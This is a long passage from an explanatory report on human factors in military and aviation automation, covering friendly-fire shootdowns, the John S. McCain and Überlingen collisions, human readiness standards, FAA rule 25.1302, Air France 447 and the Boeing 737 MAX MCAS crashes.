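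The Navy's own rules could also lead a sailor to treat an aircraft that doesn't answer correctly as a target, much as a computer would. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual warning that IFF might be malfunctioning and advising sailors to send aircraft to look at an unknown contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." The Gettysburg shot down the F/A-18 a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, and people made every decision to fire.

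These cases don't provide enough data to rank the two services. They include two Patriot shootdowns within two weeks and two Aegis mistakes 36 years apart, but there is no count of how many friendly aircraft each system tracked or how often a crew correctly held fire.

### Decisions made before the crew arrived

Ding looks further back, to how the military bought the software. It usually used the "waterfall" method, in which officials set the requirements and contractors then design, build and test the system in sequence. Operators mostly see the system at the end, when changes are expensive, so they may have to work around a hazard they could have pointed out years earlier.

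In the 1970s Matt Jaffe was an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, and had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's height was changing, and recalls screaming at his boss about it and losing the argument. The Navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting of a few hours. Without the indicator, sailors had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Crowe recommended a similar indicator about a decade later, after the Vincennes had shot down Flight 655.

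The case for blaming the system is stronger with Patriot, because testers had already seen it mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in training, and the same error killed the Tornado's crew. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that no one had robustly fixed Patriot's known problems with identification friend or foe (IFF). Investigators seldom examine the manufacturer's role in such failures. Ding counts more than 70 references to the captain in the Vincennes report and none to RCA, which built the ship's Aegis system.

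In the third accident Ding discusses, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. Its crew had been confused about which station controlled the steering and engines on a new touch-screen system. The Navy had not consulted its own human factors engineers about the system, and crews surveyed afterwards overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

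For contrast, Ding describes the planning software for the 2021 airlift from Kabul. Its Air Force developers had worked with users throughout, and when the software began to fail under the load, they made several fixes within 12 hours. This shows that close contact with users helps developers repair software quickly, but it is weak evidence about air defence because the software scheduled flights rather than selecting targets, and because its safety record, as Ding acknowledges, covers a single mission.

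The theory also fits some of the shootdowns poorly. If Crowe was right that the captain of the Vincennes would have fired anyway, Jaffe's indicator would not have saved the airliner. Ding accepts that the false missile track in the second Patriot case would have been hard to discover during development. On the Gettysburg, information failed to travel both to and from the crew. Senior officers told TWZ that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. But the crew had not reported all the failures they knew about, and no method of buying software would have fixed that.

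Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the Navy delivered the Gettysburg's software with undisclosed faults that sometimes held up identification messages inside the computer. The article relies on unnamed sources and appeared months before the official findings, so its details are uncertain. In Eyer's account, one operator recognised the F/A-18 from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck. The warning would have got through if the software had worked or if the operator had said it aloud.

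## How human factors became a requirement in procurement and certification

Matt Jaffe argued for a climb indicator on the Aegis display and lost. An engineer in that position has a better chance if a contract or safety rule already requires what operators need. The US armed forces can write such requirements into a contract before they buy a weapon, and the FAA can refuse to certify an airliner that does not meet its rules. Both have done more of this since the 1980s, though often late.

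### MANPRINT and the Comanche helicopter

The US Army started its Manpower and Personnel Integration programme, MANPRINT, in the mid-1980s. It covered the number of soldiers a weapon needs, the abilities they must have, their training, human factors engineering, safety, and health hazards. The Army wanted designers to consider these together because saving money in one area can raise costs in another. A cheaper display, for instance, may require a longer training course.

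The Comanche, a light reconnaissance helicopter, was the fullest early test of MANPRINT, the Army's human factors programme. *Human Factors Integration* (Booher, 1997) reports that the Army gave MANPRINT 17.5 per cent of the marks when it compared the competing bids, as much as reliability and logistics combined. Earlier competitions had covered human factors only under other headings, but now a company could lose the contract because of them.

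The Army had hoped that one pilot could both fly the aircraft and fight in it. Analysts used a workload model to count overloads, the moments in the planned missions when the crew would have too much to do. Without automation, the model predicted 263 overloads for one pilot and 43 for two. With automation, it predicted 10 for one pilot and none for two. The Army chose two seats, even though the extra cockpit equipment would require 12 per cent more maintenance support.

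Soldiers also worked at the contractors' sites, where they could object to a design before it was final. The Army approved one rotor change in 30 days instead of the usual 12 months. In another case, specialists disliked a rotor blade that met the specification but was hard to maintain and transport, and the redesign took 395 hours of work.

The Pentagon extended this approach to all the services as human-systems integration, which also covers living conditions and survival in combat. Its current instruction on the subject dates from April 2022. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense has been called since 2025, still listed the instruction with no amendments in September 2026.

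The Pentagon first issued MIL-STD-1472, a human engineering standard, in 1968 and published Revision H in 2020. Designers use it for details such as the spacing of switches, the size of lettering and the loudness of alarms. It binds a contractor only if the contract cites it. The standard is most useful for questions that a designer can settle by measurement, such as whether a small soldier can reach a control. Designers usually need a trial to find out whether a crew in an emergency will understand what the control does.

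### Nine levels of human readiness

Programme managers commonly rate a technology's maturity from 1, a basic scientific principle, to 9, equipment proven in service. Equipment can score well on that scale and still be hard to use. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) cites an Army system whose developers had not finished analysing the users' tasks and had no requirement that soldiers be able to carry it.

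The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021) therefore adds a matching scale for rating whether the intended users can work with the equipment safely and effectively.

| Level | What developers have done | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identified relevant human abilities and limits | Basic research and a first list of risks |
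| 2 | Worked out what the idea means for its users | Errors people make with similar equipment, and design guidelines |
| 3 | Set requirements for the users' work | Task analyses and a rough proof of concept |
| 4 | Compared possible designs | Models, mock-ups and tests of parts of the task |
| 5 | Tested a prototype in realistic parts of a mission | Results from users independent of the design team |
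| 6 | Demonstrated a working prototype | Objective measurements in a realistic simulator or the real setting, including emergencies |
| 7 | Tested the final development version where people will use it | Results across all tasks, with earlier problems resolved |
| 8 | Tested and approved the production version | Results with representative users before full production |
| 9 | Put the system into service | Continued monitoring of performance, errors and accidents |

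A human factors specialist answers a series of yes-or-no questions for each level and gives managers a single number to compare with the technology rating. The two should rise together. Early in development, the standard classes a one-level lag in human readiness as a medium risk to the programme. From technology level 6, a one-level lag is a high risk and a two-level lag is a very high risk, because the engineering design is essentially frozen at level 7. The standard cites estimates that changing a finished design can cost 60 to 100 times as much as changing it earlier.

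Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield say in *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design* that the main advantage of a human readiness level is that senior managers can understand it quickly. But the level records how much of the work developers have completed and is a weak guide to how often users will make mistakes, so two systems at level 8 could have quite different error rates.

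*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) reports that the Pentagon was adopting the standard in 2025. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, still listed it as active in 2026. Adoption makes it easier for programmes to use the scale but does not require them to.

### The FAA's rule on crew error

Airliner rules already contained one result of wartime research. The FAA prescribes a wheel-shaped knob for the landing-gear lever and a flap-shaped one for the flap lever, much like those Chapanis had fitted at Wright Field. An inspector can check a knob by looking at it, but a rule about shapes would not have addressed the danger at Nagoya, which came from how the go-around mode, the stabiliser and the pilot's push on the controls combined.

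After that crash, the FAA began a study of cockpit automation, and in June 1996 it published the resulting report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*. The study team reviewed accidents and incidents and interviewed manufacturers, airlines and pilots. It found that crews often misunderstood what the automation was doing and why, and that certification did too little to find design features that led to errors. The team made 51 recommendations.

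European regulators adopted a rule on the subject in 2007. The FAA issued the American version, section 25.1302, in *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), 17 years after the report. The section was still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

The manufacturer must show that trained pilots can safely perform every task for which they use the cockpit equipment. It must show this for each item separately and in combination with the others. The rule has four main requirements:

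- Pilots must have the controls and information that their tasks require.
- Controls and information must be clear, easy enough to reach and use when a task is urgent, and able to show pilots the effects of their actions where safety depends on it.
- Equipment must behave predictably, and pilots must be able to intervene. Makers of learned systems may find predictability hard to demonstrate.
- As far as practicable, the design must help pilots manage errors that the manufacturer can reasonably expect in service.

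The last requirement does not cover slips in hand-flying, recklessness, malice or acts under threat. For other errors, a manufacturer can make the mistake obvious and easy to reverse, put a guard over the switch, or design the system so that the mistake does no harm. An autopilot that tilts the stabiliser against a pilot's push and gives no warning would be hard to defend under the second and third requirements.

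The FAA also published guidance on how to comply. For a familiar device, drawings and a comparison with equipment the FAA has already approved may be enough. New, complex or closely connected systems need more evidence, usually including trials with pilots in a mock-up, simulator or aircraft. The FAA still has to judge the results, because no instrument can measure whether a display is "clear and unambiguous".

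### One alert, from task analysis to airline service

Suppose a manufacturer wants an airliner to warn its pilots when the fuel gauges disagree with the amount of fuel the engines have burned. The coastguard operator had both figures, but on separate pages. The alert and the trial results below are invented.

The designers start with real accidents. In 2001, pilots of an Air Transat Airbus A330 over the Atlantic noticed a fuel imbalance between the two sides. They opened a valve to feed the right engine from the left tank, and the fuel escaped through a leak near that engine. Both engines eventually stopped, but the aircraft glided to the Azores and everyone survived. Opening the valve corrects a harmless imbalance but makes a leak worse, and the two can look alike at first.

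The *task analysis* therefore lists what the pilots need to notice and decide, what information they need to make each decision, and how much time they have. The pilots have to distinguish a leak from a stuck gauge before they move any fuel. The designers also have to choose when the alert sounds. If the two fuel figures normally differ by up to 300 kilograms, an alert set at 300 would often be false. An alert set at 600 would rarely be false, but a leak of 60 kilograms a minute would take ten minutes to trigger it.

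The team then makes two mock-ups. One displays "FUEL DISAGREE", and the other adds the two fuel figures and the rate at which the gap is growing below those words. Colleagues can try these first versions, and they find the second more useful because a steadily growing gap suggests a leak. Pilots from outside the design team should test the next version.

Before the full simulator trial, the manufacturer writes down what counts as success. Every crew must notice the alert within 30 seconds, at least 19 of the 20 crews must choose the correct checklist, and none may feed fuel into a leak. The crews are made up of ordinary airline pilots because the company's test pilots know the aircraft too well. Some flights have a leak, some a faulty gauge and some neither, and the alert sounds while the crew are dealing with bad weather and a change of route.

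Four crews send fuel to the leak because an older message about uneven fuel appears before the new alert, and the checklist for that message calls for opening the valve. The new alert works as designed, so testing it alone would have missed the problem, which is why rule 25.1302 covers equipment in combination. The designers change the older checklist to begin with a check for leaks. They repeat the trial with 20 new crews, and nobody makes the mistake.

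This result gives limited assurance. By the same rule as for failure-free flying hours, 20 crews without a mistake give 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one crew in seven would feed the leak. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 100 would do so, the manufacturer would need about 300 crews without a mistake. Simulator trials are good at finding common problems but cannot establish that a serious error is rare.

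The rule assumes "qualified flightcrew members trained in their use", so the manufacturer has to identify the training that its evidence depends on. If the trial crews practised handling a leak in the simulator, airline crews need comparable practice, and a page in a manual is not enough. Once the aircraft is in service, the airline can use flight recordings and crew reports to count true and false alerts and see how pilots respond. If 38 of the first 40 alerts are false, the designers may have to reconsider the 600-kilogram threshold.

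### A steering transfer on the John S. McCain

The new bridge controls on the USS John S. McCain, the destroyer that lost ten sailors in the collision near Singapore, did not go through a comparable trial. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the ship was entering busy waters, and the sailor at the helm was struggling to steer and control the engines at once. The captain ordered a second sailor to take over the engines at the next console. While transferring the engines on touch screens, the crew accidentally moved the steering to that console too.

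The helmsman reported a loss of steering, but the steering worked and another sailor had control of it. The transfer had centred the rudder, which the helmsman had been holding slightly to the right to keep the ship straight, so the ship began to turn left. The captain ordered a lower speed. The controls for the two propeller shafts were not linked on the screen, and the second sailor slowed only the left shaft, which tightened the turn. About three minutes after the transfer, the ship collided with the tanker Alnic MC.

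The NTSB found in 2019 that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. Some of the sailors on the bridge had come from a cruiser with different steering controls, much as pilots in the 1940s had moved between aircraft with different levers. The NTSB also criticised the crew's use of a backup steering mode that allowed a sailor at one console to take control without the agreement of the sailor at the other. It advised the Navy to use that mode only in emergencies, and to apply an existing human engineering standard for ships when it modernised such systems.

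In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with mechanical ones. With two levers side by side, a sailor can feel whether both have moved. But levers alone would not have prevented the accidental transfer of steering, so the changes to training and procedure mattered at least as much. The Navy also had to refit ships already in service, which is the kind of expensive correction that readiness levels are meant to avoid.

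### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 were flying towards each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance had disabled part of the system that warned controllers of conflicts. The controller saw the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend.

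Both aircraft carried a *collision-avoidance system*, which exchanges signals with the other aircraft so that one climbs and the other descends. Seven seconds after the controller's instruction, the systems issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. The Tupolev's pilots received a second instruction from the controller and kept descending. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

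Many earlier accidents involved people who relied too much on a machine, but here the Tupolev's crew should have followed the machine's advice. The controller did not know what the devices had advised. The two devices gave coordinated instructions for opposite manoeuvres, but that coordination was lost when only one pilot obeyed. Telling crews to use their judgement under these conditions is dangerous, because two sensible crews may make different choices.

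German investigators of the Überlingen collision found that international guidance on whether to follow the controller or the collision-avoidance device was incomplete and partly contradictory. The danger was already clear in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller instead of the device. The avoiding manoeuvre injured about 100 people. Japan asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to clarify the guidance, but the agency had not done so by the time of the Überlingen collision.

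In November 2003 the agency made explicit that pilots must follow the device even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Engineers later improved the software so that it reverses its instructions more reliably when one aircraft does not comply. The rule still depends on working equipment in both aircraft. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet collided over Brazil, killing 154 people. The jet's transponder was not transmitting, and neither crew received a warning.

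### Waivers, late changes and doubtful savings

Certification has more force than most procurement policy because a manufacturer cannot sell an airliner without it. But the requirements normally depend on when the manufacturer applied. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012, so rule 25.1302 did not automatically cover it. Congress ordered wider reforms after the aircraft's two crashes.

Military policy has more exceptions. A DoD (2020) instruction lets the official who approves a major programme's engineering plan waive required elements, including specialist subjects such as human-systems integration. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, a new process for setting military requirements also replaced the old one in January 2026, almost four years after the Pentagon issued its human-systems instruction.

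A bigger obstacle is often the contract. Ratanaphruks (2026) explains in *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop* that if a contract does not require human factors work, a bidder that includes it may lose to a cheaper one. Formal reviews may also be too infrequent for software that changes every few weeks. Ratanaphruks scored ten military software programmes and found that those with more suitable contracts and more contact with users tended to produce better results. One artillery system did well under traditional contractors because soldiers tested it repeatedly during development. The sample was small, and newer programmes may have scored well partly because their faults had had less time to emerge.

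Booher, who directed MANPRINT from 1986 to 1995 according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, made the largest claims for its savings. He credited MANPRINT with avoiding $3.29 billion in costs, 91 deaths and 116 disabling injuries over the Comanche's first 20 years of service, a forecast based on the records of older helicopters. The Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004, before any had entered service, so none of these benefits materialised.

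For the Apache Longbow helicopter, Booher reported savings of $269 million from 80 design corrections. Analysts had calculated the savings from only five of them, a total of $16.8 million, and Booher multiplied that by 16 to cover all 80. One chart in the same work describes the five as "high payoff", so they are a poor basis for estimating the rest. Two of the five saved only about $190,000 each on average. If the other 75 corrections were like those two, the total savings would be about $31 million.

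The Fox, an armoured vehicle that detects chemical and nuclear contamination, provides better evidence because its savings appeared within a year, though it is still one case chosen by an advocate. The Army cut the Fox's crew from four to three, and the vehicle failed its operational test. For $60,000, specialists then modelled the crew's work and combined two workstations into one. Booher estimates that this saved $2 million to $4 million in redesign and testing, and perhaps the whole programme.

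The evidence that these requirements prevent accidents is weaker. The readiness standard cites estimates that human error accounts for 60 to 90 per cent of accidents in many kinds of system, but better design would prevent only some of those errors. Accident records cannot isolate the effect of rule 25.1302, just as they could not isolate the effect of crew resource management. The case for these requirements rests mainly on particular hazards that trials found early or investigators found after people died.

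Most AI developers have faced no equivalent requirement. The National Academies found in 2022 that AI development often did not follow good human-systems practice. They describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists in controlled tests but unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers learned why only by watching it in use there, and they noted that nobody had required such a trial beforehand.

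## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX: assumptions about pilots that failed

Manufacturers may count on the crew when they argue that an aircraft is safe, so a wrong assumption about pilots is a design fault. Three crashes exposed such assumptions. On Air France Flight 447, in 2009, the autopilot lost its airspeed readings and disconnected, leaving two surprised co-pilots to fly by hand. On two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, the pilots were already flying by hand when an automatic system acted on a false reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

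### Air France 447: 263 seconds

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. During the flight, the captain went to rest and left the two co-pilots in charge, with the less experienced one flying. About ten minutes later, at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the *pitot probes*, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed.

Without reliable speeds, the flight computers also changed from *normal law*, which prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to *alternate law*, which doesn't. A wing stalls when its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The timeline comes from the final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau.

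| Seconds after disconnection | What the pilots did | What the aircraft did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot flying took the controls and pulled the nose up | The stall warning sounded twice, briefly, and the speed on the left display fell from 275 knots to 60 |
| 11 | The other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds and mentioned alternate law | The nose rose to 11 degrees |
| 31 | The other co-pilot had by now noticed the climb and was asking for a descent | The left speed display became correct again, at 223 knots |
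| 46 | The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled back | A continuous stall warning began |
| About 61 | The pilot flying kept pulling | All three speed displays agreed, at 185 knots, and the aircraft neared its peak of 38,000 feet |
| 92 | The other co-pilot took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost at once without saying so | The aircraft was falling |
| About 100 | The captain had just returned | The stall warning stopped, with the angle of attack above 40 degrees |
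| About 132 | The pilot flying pushed the nose down | The speeds became valid and the stall warning started again |
| About 222 | Both co-pilots moved their sidesticks at once, and the pilot flying handed over control | The angle of attack stayed above 35 degrees |
| 263 | | The recording ended with the nose 16 degrees up and the aircraft falling at almost 11,000 feet a minute |

The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning relied on angle-of-attack readings, which the computers rejected as unreliable, reasonably, whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. The stall was so deep that the measured speed had fallen below that limit. When the pilot flying finally and correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings recovered and the warning returned. Anyone judging actions by whether they silenced the warning would have concluded that lowering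 the nose was wrong, though nobody can tell whether the pilot reasoned this way.

The other co-pilot could not feel that his colleague was still pulling back, because Airbus sidesticks do not move together.

### Surprise and missing practice

The BEA set up a group of pilots, a cognitive scientist and a doctor to study the crew's behaviour. It concluded that the failure had taken the pilots completely by surprise, that their first control movements were too large, and that they never understood the aircraft was stalling. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes its finding that "inappropriate control inputs" destabilised the flight path. The messages on the crew's screen did not help, because they listed a series of consequences without naming the blocked probes.

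Both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator in the previous six months. According to the BEA, neither had practised it or trained to hand-fly at cruising altitude, where the thin air makes an aircraft more sensitive to the controls. The captain had once practised a stall at 33,000 feet, but in a different type of Airbus nearly twenty years earlier, and he was out of the cockpit when the stall began.

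Long-haul pilots do very little manual flying in ordinary work. The pilot flying had logged 368 hours in six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes at each, he had less than three hours of manual flying, all at low altitude. Lack of practice may not be the whole explanation, though, since people in the out-of-the-loop experiments were slow to take over after one short session.

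Flying reports that the BEA recommended more realistic exercises, better simulators and a review of how stall warnings work at very low speed. Airlines had commonly taught pilots to apply full thrust at the first signs of a stall and lose as little height as possible. That works near the ground, where pilots mostly practiced, but engines have little extra thrust available at 38,000 feet. Manufacturers and regulators changed the instruction so that pilots lower the nose first and accept the loss of height.

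In January 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. That November it required airlines to train pilots in full stalls as well as approaches to a stall, and gave them until 2019 because many simulators could not reproduce a full stall accurately. The FAA made the rule less in response to Air France 447 than to a crash near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, in which the captain had also pulled back on the controls when the stall warning came on. European airlines had to provide similar training from 2016.

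A pilot in a stall lesson expects a stall. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave airline pilots familiar emergencies in a simulator, sometimes in the form used in training and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots responded well when the emergencies matched their training, but were slower and less consistent when they were unexpected. Airlines can vary the timing and circumstances of an exercise, but they cannot fully reproduce the surprise of a failure on an uneventful night flight.

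### Who was responsible for the hazard?

Ice had blocked such probes before. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* reports that Airbus and Air France knew of the problem and had started to modify aircraft two days before the crash. The European regulator had confirmed that the failure was severe but had decided not to require the change.

A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023. On 21 May 2026 an appeal court convicted them. It fined each company the maximum of 225,000 euros, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court believed they could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with icing and inadequate training. Both companies told reporters they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026).

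The court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", while the BEA had listed the pilots' actions among the causes. The two findings can be reconciled, because the pilots' control inputs stalled the aircraft, but the companies had known about the failure that started the sequence and had known that pilots needed training to handle it.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX is an update of an airliner that first flew in the 1960s. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser to bring the nose down.

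NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how MCAS worked. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for up to about ten seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse this with electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS acted again. To stop it permanently, they had to cut electric power to the stabiliser with two switches between the seats. They then had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

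Boeing originally intended MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016 it extended the system to lower speeds, where the stabiliser had to move further to have the same effect, so the limit for one activation rose from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Pulling back on the control column stops some other automatic movements of a 737's stabiliser, but it did not stop MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling. An automatic system had also moved the stabiliser against the pilot's elevators at Nagoya, but that system raised the nose, whereas MCAS lowered it.

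The 737 MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight, so it could not detect a false reading by comparing the two. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so crews had no name for what it did.

### Three flights with a faulty sensor

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off in Indonesia with one sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. Alerts showed that the captain's and first officer's instruments disagreed on speed and altitude. After the stabiliser had moved automatically several times, the crew noticed the pattern and cut its power with the cut-off switches. The captain then turned the power back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut it off again. The crew finished the flight using the hand wheel. Afterwards,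 the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing instruments but not about the stabiliser's movements.

The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots corrected it each time until near the end, when the captain handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

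Nine days later, the FAA described the effects of a false reading in an emergency directive and told pilots to use the cut-off switches and leave them off. Boeing then named MCAS in a message to airlines. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 therefore had information the Lion Air crews had lacked.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after that flight left Addis Ababa, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the other. MCAS acted twice. The captain only partly corrected the first movement, and the crew then used the cut-off switches while the stabiliser was still tilted nose-down. Both pilots had to keep pulling back on their control columns. They tried the hand wheel, but air loads make it very hard to turn at high speed, and the engines were still at take-off thrust. The flight recorder showed two short electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so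 somebody had apparently restored power to the electric trim. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people aboard.

### From an assumption to a single sensor

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. Engineers moved the stabiliser in a simulator as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, felt the column become heavier, and corrected the problem.

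Boeing assumed that ordinary crews would do the same. They would easily recognise the movement, pull back, trim away the extra force at once, and follow a memorised procedure if the stabiliser kept moving. The NTSB notes that Boeing used these assumptions for all its models and that FAA guidance supported them. On this basis, Boeing classified unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it would add to the crew's work or reduce control of the aircraft but would not cause a crash.

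A "major" failure is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, so a single sensor was good enough. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the design would have broken the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. Boeing classified the failure by the danger that would remain after the pilots responded, and engineers then used that classification to decide how much protection the pilots needed.

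The simulator tests reproduced the moving stabiliser but not the faulty sensor that would set it off, so they left out the stick shaker and the speed and altitude alerts, which would have come on together. Each alert has its own explanation and checklist. Another alert would have warned pilots that the two sensors disagreed, but Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display, so it did not work on either of the aircraft that crashed. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser also assumed continuous movement, but MCAS stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switches and started again five seconds later.

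### Four seconds

Under FAA guidance for test flights, a test pilot waits before correcting a deliberate malfunction, allowing at least one second to recognise the problem and one to three seconds to react. According to GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), written by a human factors group at a manufacturers' association, an international panel of regulators found that companies seemed to treat these figures as a design assumption, expecting airline pilots to respond correctly within four seconds.

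The panel found no studies supporting that figure. FAA research on private pilots had recorded delays of many seconds and sometimes minutes, and airline pilots in Casner's study also took much longer than the guidance allowed. Unlike a test pilot, an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't know which fault is coming or what to do about it.

A few seconds' delay in responding to MCAS made a large difference. A full activation moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds, so a pilot who reacted in four would have stopped it at about 1.1 degrees. Boeing had evidence of a slower reaction years before either crash. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the MAX records that one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

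If, for example, a sensor gave a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours and one crew in 100 failed to recover, there would be one crash in 10 million hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. To meet the limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 simulator crews without a failure, and no manufacturer could run a trial that large. Adding a second sensor is a much cheaper way to reach the same level of safety.

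After the Lion Air crash, the FAA made a similar estimate. It assumed that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly, and still calculated that the fleet, if left uncorrected, might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, according to the House Transportation Committee. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash came about three months later.

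### Could better crews have recovered?

Many pilots have argued that a well-trained crew would have survived. A different crew survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash. The Ethiopian crew could have reduced thrust and used the electric switches to level the aircraft before cutting the power, as the FAA's directive had suggested. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, the US safety board objected that it included too little about the crew, and argued that they could have recovered by following the existing procedures. Other A330 and A340 crews had also kept control after losing their airspeed readings in ice.

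These are good reasons to improve training. They show that recovery was possible, but a safety case requires an estimate of how often ordinary crews would recover. The three MCAS flights are too few to give a rate, and investigators looked closely at the successful one only because the aircraft crashed the next day. Still, two failures in three are hard to reconcile with the assumption that almost every crew would succeed. Even the successful crew needed several activations to see the pattern, so they responded more slowly than Boeing had assumed.

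FAA rules require that pilots be able to counter such a failure "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength". The design did not meet that standard if only an unusually good crew could have saved these aircraft. Boeing had not tested whether competent airline pilots could do it when faced with a faulty sensor and all the alerts. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, flew the MAX failure in a simulator. He told Congress that even knowing what was coming, he could see how crews would run out of time and altitude.

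The argument about pilot skill is stronger for Air France 447 than for the MAX. Once the airspeed readings were lost, a pilot had to fly the aircraft by hand, and keeping the nose and thrust roughly where they were would probably have been enough. But the airline was responsible for the pilots' training, and more skilled pilots would still have had a stall warning that stopped in a deep stall. Boeing could change the MAX's software to remove most of the need for pilots to rescue the aircraft.

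### The redesign and the 2020 law

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling the column. Boeing also made the sensor-disagreement alert work on every aircraft. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020 and required pilots to train for the failure in a simulator. The FAA (2022) summary of its review covers crew alerts and compliance with rule 25.1302.

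In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Three asked it to have Boeing and other airliner manufacturers recheck their assumptions about how pilots would respond, taking into account every alert a failure might set off, and to notify foreign regulators. Two asked for tested methods of checking such assumptions and for rules requiring their use. The last two concerned systems to show pilots which of many alerts to deal with first. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in the announcement that crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

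A panel appointed by the US Transportation Department called FAA certification "effective" in January 2020 and saw no value in certifying updated aircraft as if they were new, according to Claims Journal's *FAA's Assumptions in Boeing 737 Max Approval Faulted by Experts* (2020). But the panel recommended that tests include several failures at once and use pilots like those who would fly the aircraft.

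Congress went further in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act told the FAA to:

- require safety assessments of significant design changes to consider realistic pilot response times and effects on the whole aircraft;
- review, with outside experts, the assumptions that it and manufacturers make about pilots;
- have manufacturers evaluate new airliners with airline pilots of varying experience, including pilots from foreign airlines;
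- teach its certification staff about the effects of automation on pilots.

The Act also forbids the FAA to certify a new or amended airliner unless the manufacturer has based its assumptions about pilot response times on tests, analysis or other technical evidence. This provision addresses the four-second assumption more directly than any other in the Act, but Congress set no date for it to take effect. It applies only after the FAA issues regulations in response to the expert review, and the FAA decides which of the review's recommendations need regulations.

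### Progress by 2026

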